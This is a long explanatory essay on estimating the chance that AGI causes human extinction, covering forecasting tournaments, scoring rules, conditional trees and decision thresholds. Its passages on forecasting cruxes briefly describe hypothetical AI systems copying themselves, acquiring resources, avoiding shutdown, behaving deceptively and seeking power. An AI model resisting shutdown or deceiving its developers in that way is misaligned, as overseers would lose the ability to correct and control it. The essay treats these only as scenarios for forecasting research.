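These objections could justify cutting the weight from 5% to 1%, or even to 0.1%, but hardly to one in a million. A weight of 0.1% would put Joel's estimate at about 1 in 10,000. To stay near 1 in 10 million, he has to be almost certain that people such as Hinton and Hubinger haven't noticed anything he has missed.

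### When no single number fits

Joel now has several candidate estimates. The chain gives 1 in 4.5 million, the correction for model error raises this to 1 in 10,000, and a small weight on other people's views can raise it to 1 in 200. He may find no good reason to choose any one of them.

Some philosophers think a person doesn't need to have an exact credence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* summarises an example from Adam Elga, in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked for the probability that the next object is toothpaste, many philosophers find it natural to answer with a range, such as 10% to 80%, which they call an imprecise credence. DiGiovanni argues that choosing one exact number in cases like this favours some ways of weighing the evidence over others for no reason. Elga disagrees and, as Easwaran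 notes, argues that there is no reasonable way to make decisions with imprecise credences. Hájek thinks a rational person may sometimes have no credence at all, which is close to the position of people who decline to give a figure.

A person can be unsure which of several risks is the true one and still have a single credence. Joel was 90% sure that the danger was imaginary and put the risk at 5% if it was real, so his credence was 1 in 200. If he can't say whether he is 90% or 99.9% sure, his credence is imprecise, and he should report a range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200.

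New evidence moves both ends of such a range. An event that is 100 times as likely if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't would change Joel's range to roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 3. A lower end of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence, so a range "from zero to 1 in 1,000" only partly avoids the problem with an estimate of zero.

Joel could also report only an upper limit, such as "below 1 in 1,000". This is easier to defend than an exact number because he doesn't have to know whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion if his argument is right. If he trusts the argument at 99% and is confident that the risk is at most 5% if it fails, his credence is at most about 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. But the limit has to account for every doubt he takes seriously. Giving 5% weight to people who say 10% would by itself raise his credence to at least 1 in 200,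 which is above the limit.

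## Can anyone tell whether one small estimate is better than another?

Marta puts the chance of extinction by December 2076 at 1 in 1,000, and Joel puts it at 1 in 10 million. If people are still alive then, that will hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates, because both Marta and Joel expected it. If everyone has died, nobody will be left to check. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence about whose estimates deserve more trust.

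### Scoring forecasts near zero

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome into a number that measures how good the forecast was. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, and lower is better on both. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, her Brier score is p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does. Her logarithmic score is −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't happen and −ln(p) if it does.

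| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% (Marta) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 0.00001% (Joel) | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9999998 | 0.0000001 | 16.1 |
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% differ by about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic score. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives Brier scores of 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. That gap is about 200 times the difference in Brier score between the 1% and 0.01% forecasts.

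The logarithmic score separates small forecasts clearly only if the event happens, in which case anyone who said zero gets an infinite penalty. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate those scores. As long as people survive, a forecast of exactly zero gets the best score, even though it is the hardest to defend.

Both rules are proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes. But near zero, the reward for honesty is tiny. Suppose a tournament deducts $1,000 from a prize for each point of Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% but writes 0.01% loses an average of (0.01 − 0.0001)² × $1,000, or about ten cents, more than if she had written 1%.

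We will learn little about which group estimated the risk better by scoring the XPT's extinction forecasts for 2030. If humanity survives, the AI experts' median of 0.02% will have a Brier score only 0.00000004 worse than the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%, and it would score worse even if the experts had been right about the risk.

### How many cases it would take

A long run of cases can test a small probability. If an event has a 1% chance in each of 300 independent cases, the chance that it never happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without the event begin to cast doubt on a stated rate of 1%. The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, which is 3,000 for Marta's estimate, 30,000 for a rate of 0.01% and 30 million for Joel's.

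It takes fewer cases to show that an estimated rate is too low than to show that it is too high. If someone estimates a rate of 0.01% and the event happens even once in 300 cases, she has either underestimated the rate or been unlucky, because the chance of that happening if her estimate is right is only about 3%.

We can observe only one outcome for humanity, and surviving the next fifty years would be very weak evidence against even an alarming estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a reader thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the right figure for that period. If humanity survives, she should raise her credence in the lower figure from 50% to 50.2%. If she had instead been evenly split between 10% and 0.01%, she should raise it to 52.6%.

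Dividing the fifty years into fifty yearly forecasts doesn't create more evidence. The fifty logarithmic scores add up to the score for the whole period, because the chance of surviving fifty years is the product of the yearly chances.

A forecaster could instead estimate small probabilities for many unrelated events, such as plane crashes and earthquakes. Three thousand forecasts at 1 in 1,000 would show whether Marta's estimates of that size are accurate, but not whether she understands AGI. Joel could never make enough forecasts to test a probability of 1 in 10 million.

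### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

Researchers can at least check how people have done on shorter-term questions about the same subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the XPT's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these questions were about what AI systems could do, including how well they would score on MATH (a set of competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice test across many subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

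| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups' estimates were too low every time, and the superforecasters' were lower. The superforecasters' median date for an olympiad gold medal was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

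The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. Both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Different specialists answered the climate and AI questions, but the pattern suggests that some of the experts' success on AI came from a tendency to expect fast change in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

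Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Predicting no change scores very well on such questions for the same reason that answering zero does.

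The most accurate participants in the XPT were not noticeably more or less worried about long-run risks than the least accurate. Its results therefore don't support favoring either low or high estimates on the grounds that good forecasters give them.

The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run beliefs, and it measured much of that accuracy on questions about hydrogen, bioweapons or nuclear weapons. The result therefore doesn't show whether people who are well calibrated in the short run are also well calibrated in the long run, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) had listed as an open question. Answering it requires knowing how the long-run questions turned out.

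An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks the most. Predictions by Steinhardt and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. The paper recommends keeping records of forecasters' accuracy, because knowing who predicts AI progress best would help weight longer-term forecasts.

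It is uncertain how much weight a short-run record deserves when judging a fifty-year forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in the Good Judgment tournaments was open for 214 days, and fifty years is about 85 times as long. They also cite research by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some questions 25 years ahead, although the experts were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less. Forecasters may therefore have some skill decades ahead on some subjects, but those questions were about slow-moving variables in world politics, for which past decades are a better guide than they are for AGI.

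### Predicting other forecasters' answers

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, as the XPT did for its distant questions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting people with good forecasting records into two groups that work separately. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

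Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that people guessing each other's answers will settle on the truth. The truth could be a Schelling point, an answer on which people converge without talking to each other. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best guess at their answer is the most accurate one.

People rewarded for matching each other's estimates could also agree on a number that took little or no work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They would say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these numbers, none of them gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious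 modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win.

Hard work seems unlikely to bring forecasters to a single estimate of the chance that AGI causes extinction. The XPT's forecasters worked for months and still disagreed by orders of magnitude.

The method has done well where researchers could test it. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They promised one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the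 group rewarded for accuracy.

This shows that predicting good forecasters' answers can motivate people as well as predicting events does, but not that good forecasters are right about extinction. In the experiment, the superforecasters had current data and long experience with similar questions, and their answers were close to the truth. If a panel shares a mistake about AGI, people who predict the panel's answers well will repeat that mistake.

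Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can go wrong. Forecasters may adjust their answers to match a bias they expect in the other group, put in too little work, or agree on answers with friends in that group. Someone may also know something the others don't. If each of fifty people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a large group solves much of that problem.

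It wouldn't help Joel if his colleagues had heard his reasons and rejected them. If he expects the other group's median to be 0.38%, he should predict 0.38%, even if he privately believes 1 in 10 million. His answer may also barely affect his prize. If prizes are based on the squared distance between probabilities, predicting 1 in 10 million when the median is 1 in 1,000 gives a squared distance of only about one millionth. An organiser would have to measure distances in orders of magnitude to give people a reason to care about such differences.

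In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock allow that the gains from these methods may be modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would be very valuable.

### Two months of argument

Argument might settle which estimate is better when results can't. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a forum and met one-to-one on video calls, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

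The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. At least some of the small convergence was therefore a response to the news.

These figures are for existential catastrophe by 2100, not extinction alone, so neither the 0.12% nor the 20% can be read directly as an extinction estimate. However, Rosenberg and colleagues sometimes call the outcome extinction, and they used the XPT's extinction forecasts to choose the sceptics.

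By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive, because the groups still differed widely when asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The worried group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

They disagreed more about what would happen after 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main points of dispute:

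- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world about four centuries later than the other group did, so an uneventful 2030s would do little to show which group was right.

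The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and should change their minds about the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so people who disagree this much should not expect any single early result to make them agree.

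Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Following them can be reasonable, because trusted people may have learned something new. But if members of a group wait for one another to change their minds first, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Early questions that should move an estimate

A person's answers to questions about related events can show whether her small estimate fits her other beliefs. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree links several such events to a final outcome, which in this study was AI reducing the human population to fewer than 5,000 at some time before 2100. Each branch gives the probability of that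 outcome for one combination of the events happening or not happening.

One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. She (or he) gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. If that happened, the estimate would rise to 10%. The estimate if it doesn't happen, x, follows from the other numbers:

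0.1% = 0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × x

This gives x ≈ 0.05%. Half of this forecaster's extinction risk therefore depends on an event that should be visible by 2030. If it hasn't happened by then, the estimate should fall by about half.

The same arithmetic limits how low an estimate can go. Extinction can't be less likely than a warning event followed by extinction. The superforecasters gave an average chance of 6% that by 2050 AI would kill over a million people without anyone intending it and experts would then judge the world's response ineffective. If Joel accepts this 6% and keeps his estimate of 1 in 10 million, he must believe the chance of extinction after such a disaster is at most 1 in 600,000. Marta's estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows a chance of up to 1 in 60. Joel may be willing to defend his figure, but many people would find theirs too low after doing this calculation.

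The next table shows how much some of the events would change people's estimates. Up to eight sceptical superforecasters and between four and six worried experts answered each question. A multiple of 1 means that the event would make no difference on average.

| Event | Superforecasters' average chance of it | Their extinction estimate would be multiplied by | The experts' would be multiplied by |
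|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | 6% | 23 | Not asked |
| AI restricts many people's money, votes or movement, by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 1.9 |
| Developers or other experts conclude that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively, after a costly incident, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that sought power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
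| AI passes a demanding Turing test, by 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| AI matches human intelligence, by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

These averages depend heavily on individuals. The superforecaster whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 10% accounts for nearly all of the 13 in the second row, since the other seven's estimates would not have changed on average. The questions showed no statistically significant differences in how informative they were for the superforecasters.

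Combinations of events can matter more. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.94% on average. That average would rise to 6.21% if experts came to think that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be cheap and practical to make, and AI then killed a million people as described above. Two people had already raised their overall estimates about fourfold since the first survey. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or working through the scenarios may have been the reason.

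### Should fast AI progress reduce trust in low estimates?

Todd's review found that AI has continued to advance faster than many forecasters expected. This is relevant to extinction estimates if they are based on the same view of AI as the forecasts of its progress.

The case for revising even low estimates that don't depend on AGI arriving late is that people who misjudged what AI could do may also be wrong about its limits. Suppose someone would put the risk at 1% if her argument for safety were flawed. If those errors lead her to raise the chance of a flaw from 1% to 3%, the risk from that possibility rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300.

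The four AI results from the XPT give a rough idea of how much trust should shift. If they were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depend largely on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and 3 to 1 may be fairer.

Suppose a reader had given equal weight to the two groups' median estimates of extinction by 2100, 0.38% and the experts' 3%, which average 1.7%. If she applies the full 3 to 1 ratio to extinction, she will now give the experts 75% of the weight and arrive at 2.3%. That is a modest change for such a striking set of misses, and it assumes that skill at one task transfers completely to the other.

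There are good reasons to doubt that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to forecasts of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the XPT's experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction, even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Forecasters can predict a benchmark score by extending a trend with many data points, but an extinction forecast depends on what goals AI systems will have, how people will respond and whether anyone could survive, and forecasters have no trend to extend for these.

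The sceptics in the conditional-trees study also said in advance that more capable AI would not worry them much more. On average, they would not have changed their extinction estimates if AI matched human intelligence by 2040. If such progress happens and their estimates stay the same, critics can't fairly accuse them of ignoring evidence, but can still argue that they should have given it more weight from the start.

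Superforecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expect AI to beat their own forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than the experts' median of 2030. Raising the superforecasters' current forecasts of AI progress to make up for their errors in 2022 may therefore correct the same error twice.

Old estimates that relied on slow progress, including many from 2022, should therefore lose the most trust. Recent estimates from people who expect AGI soon but think it very unlikely to kill everyone have lost much less support. These people can still make their views easier to test by writing down in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much. The superforecaster with the 0.1% estimate has already done so, and in 2030 anyone will be able to ask whether that estimate has moved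 to about 0.05% or to 10%.

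## Does it matter for decisions whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million?

Marta and Joel may never learn whose estimate was better, but long before 2076 both may have to vote on AI laws or on funding for safety research. Whether they should vote differently depends on how much is at stake, what the measure costs and how much it would lower the risk.

### Expected deaths and regulators' limits

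The expected number of deaths is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For the 8 billion or so people alive today, the figures are:

| Chance of extinction within fifty years | Expected deaths | Expected deaths per year | Yearly risk to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Marta) | 8 million | 160,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 160 | 1 in 50 million |
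| 1 in 10 million (Joel) | 800 | 16 | 1 in 500 million |

Joel thinks that AGI will almost certainly not cause extinction, but that if it does, it will kill everyone. His figure of 800 deaths is therefore an average, not a prediction that 800 people will die. The average lets us compare a small chance of an enormous loss with ordinary dangers. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so by Marta's estimate AGI is, on average, about a seventh as deadly as traffic.

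Regulators set limits for much smaller disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public living near an industrial hazard, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between the two, it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Marta's 1 in 50,000 is in this middle range, and the other two figures in the table are in the broadly acceptable range.

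Limits for accidents that kill many people at once are stricter. The same regulator considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives 1 in 800 billion per year for an accident that kills 8 billion, or 1 in 16 billion over fifty years. Even Joel's estimate is 1,600 times the fifty-year limit. The original limit was meant for single industrial sites, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a risk can be negligible for each person and still far too high for a society.

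Other industries have similar rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage, which in most cases would kill few people or none. The US Bureau of Reclamation sees a growing case for repairing a dam once expected deaths exceed one per thousand years. Aviation authorities want any single failure that would destroy an airliner to have at most about a one in a billion chance per flight hour. Marta's estimate works out at about 1 in 440 million per hour, more than twice that limit, and extinction would kill everyone on Earth rather than a few hundred passengers.

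A limit on individual risk protects each person from bearing an unfair share of the danger, so it doesn't depend on how many others are exposed. Suppose each person in a town of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. If the risks are independent, the town loses about one person every ten years. If the risk is instead a single explosion that would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the explosion would also destroy the town. After extinction, nobody could rebuild or learn from the mistake. Growiec and Prettner add that people can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for the death of everyone, so humanity may have reason to accept less risk than its members do.

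Limits on acceptable risk also depend on the benefits. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports on a study in which 272 specialists put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if nobody takes further precautions. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, which is far less than extinction. One of the researchers said that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. But some people expect AGI to make everyone on Earth rich, a benefit that aviation doesn't offer.

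Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk faster growth from AI could justify. In their model, a planner can let AI take over the economy, which raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but carries some chance that everyone dies immediately. The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if the coefficient is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. The planner should therefore accept a risk of one in a million in all three cases, but a risk of one in a thousand only in the first two. Both 1.5 and 2 are within the range that economists have estimated from people's behaviour.

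### Future generations and Pascal's mugging

Extinction would also prevent all future lives. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) cites one of the more conservative estimates of their number by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, 10¹⁴. With that estimate, Joel's probability of 1 in 10 million gives an expected loss of 10 million lives, more than the 8 million Marta gets when she counts only people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which raises Joel's expected loss to 10¹⁷ lives. People disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss, and the answer can change the total by far more than the factor of 10,000 between Marta's and Joel's probabilities.

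Counting so many lives has the awkward consequence that almost any chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else a person could do. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The expected gain of 100 happy days exceeds the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

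In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to the future of humanity instead of magic. In a pub, he tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. He says a brewery is developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant should buy him a pint of its ale.

Joel's estimate of 1 in 10 million is a billion times higher than the probability in Bostrom's story, so taking that risk seriously isn't the same as giving in to the mugger. But a donor has to consider the chance that her own gift prevents extinction. If it would remove a billionth of the risk, that chance is 1 in a trillion on Marta's estimate and 1 in 10 quadrillion on Joel's, which is the same probability at which Pascal gave up his wallet.

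### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

One way to escape the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should do this, while Nicholas Smith argues only that they may. Ignoring small probabilities in this way is compatible with Cromwell's rule, because a person can keep a positive credence and still leave it out of her decisions. She must then choose a threshold, and Kosonen describes three that differ enormously.

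| Who | Threshold | Reason | Estimates that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | 1 in 1,000 only |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day | 1 in 1,000 only |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | He ignores the chance of at least 50 tails in a row | All three |

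Even an estimate of 1 in 100 billion would count under Monton's threshold. Under Buffon's, a tiny difference between estimates can determine whether a risk counts at all. An estimate of 1 in 9,999 counts as about 800,000 expected deaths, while 1 in 10,001 counts as none, and nobody can estimate the risk from AGI precisely enough to tell those two numbers apart. A 1 in 9,999 chance of a single death would also count for more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of extinction. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that someone who ignores small probabilities will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With Buffon's threshold, she would see no benefit in reducing a risk from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in a billion.

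The result also depends on how finely Marta divides the outcomes, even though the danger is the same however she does it. Her 1 in 1,000 is above Buffon's threshold if she treats "AGI causes extinction within fifty years" as one outcome. If she lists extinction in each of the fifty years separately, each has a chance of about 1 in 50,000, and she ignores them all. If she combines AGI with nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that might kill everyone, the total might be well above the threshold even with Joel's estimate for AGI.

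Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. It sets extinction aside only if the total chance of an outcome at least that bad is below the threshold, so dividing the risk by year or by cause makes no difference. Kosonen argues that this total is too high to ignore, even for the coming century. On her view, someone using tail discounting can't dismiss extinction from AGI just because AGI contributes only one in a million to the total.

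Even this version has trouble near the threshold, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that every alternative has a drawback. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

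He can refuse one of the trades, but that means turning down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A person can justify it by putting a ceiling on how valuable outcomes can be, but this has odd results too. If many good lives in distant galaxies had already brought total value close to the ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would hardly matter.

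If he accepts every trade, he is reckless. Recklessness implies that some gambles are better than every prize they could yield, so a winner would always want to swap the prize for a new ticket. It also implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

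The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends something close to the reckless view, which he calls fanaticism, partly because anyone who rejects it must at some point refuse a trade like the devil's. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that precise threshold rules lead either to similarly fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

These puzzles give us good reason to distrust arguments that combine a tiny probability with an astronomical number of future lives, but much less reason to ignore a one in a million chance that everyone now alive will die, since people wear seat belts on car journeys that are less likely than that to kill them.

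### Can these probabilities guide policy at all?

So far, we have assumed that a government has a probability to work with. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it doesn't have one worth using. They object to basing policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, but not to forecasting in general or to giving probabilities to unique events. They think predictions of AI's benchmark scores and economic effects can help governments.

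One argument starts from the idea that a government must be able to justify limits on people's freedom. A gambler can ignore a tipster's odds, but a company that has to stop releasing its AI models is entitled to an explanation. On this view, there are three ways a forecaster could provide one.

One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the result by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

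A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global disaster. The danger from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

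The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's judgement. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or higher, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. In their written reasons, the forecasters speculated about what AI might do but gave no quantitative models.

Track records can't show whose judgement to trust, because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

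Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment among those who work on AI safety. The logarithmic score also penalizes a mistaken zero so severely that an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

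Some critics of extinction-risk estimates worry about officials using them in cost-benefit analysis. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could justify stopping AI development, although no sound method produced it. These critics recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people forecast elections and wars successfully, so pointing to those forecasts doesn't answer them. A better reply is that they describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Poor evidence justifies a wide range of estimates, and a wide range can still be enough for a decision. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above one in 100 million, Marta and Joel should both support it without having to settle which of them is right.

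A government also can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. If it rejects a safety programme as poor value for money, it is acting as if the risk were below some level, which an analyst can calculate. The same is true of the policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They would require every measure to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, which excludes measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. Someone who thought the risk was close to zero would exclude the same measures. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader suggested that governments should also check whether their policies would do more good than harm if the risk is high.

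These replies weaken the argument about legitimacy less than the others. It is reasonable to require stronger evidence for a ban than for a research grant, because only the ban takes away a freedom. But low estimates need evidence too. An official who rejects a measure because the risk is "one in a million" is relying on an estimate produced by no better method than an estimate of 10%.

### How much does an action lower the risk?

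Another reader of the essay pointed out that policy depends on what an intervention would change, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The chance of extinction is then close to zero, but only because people will act, so it would be a mistake to cancel the mission because the risk is low. Similarly, Joel's estimate for AGI may be tiny because he expects companies and governments to spend heavily on safety. If so, the low estimate doesn't justify cutting that spending.

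A break-even calculation gives the lowest risk at which a measure is worth its cost. If the measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk, N people would die, and the government will pay up to V to save one life, the break-even risk is

p = C / (r × N × V)

Take a research programme that costs $1 billion and would remove 1% of the risk, whatever the risk is. If the government will pay up to $1 million per life and counts only the 8 billion people alive now, then

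p = $1 billion / (1% × 8 billion × $1 million) = 1 in 80,000

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Marta) | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 80 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Joel) | 8 | $125 million |

Marta should vote for the programme, and Joel and anyone who puts the risk at one in a million should vote against it. For this decision, it matters a great deal whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, but not whether it is one in a million or one in 10 million.

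Other assumptions move the break-even point. If the government will pay $10 million per life, it falls to 1 in 800,000, just above an estimate of one in a million. If the same money could save lives for $5,000 each through a health programme in a poor country, it rises to 1 in 400, and even Marta should prefer that programme. If the government counts 10¹⁴ future lives at the original $1 million each, it falls to one in a billion, and Joel should vote in favour too.

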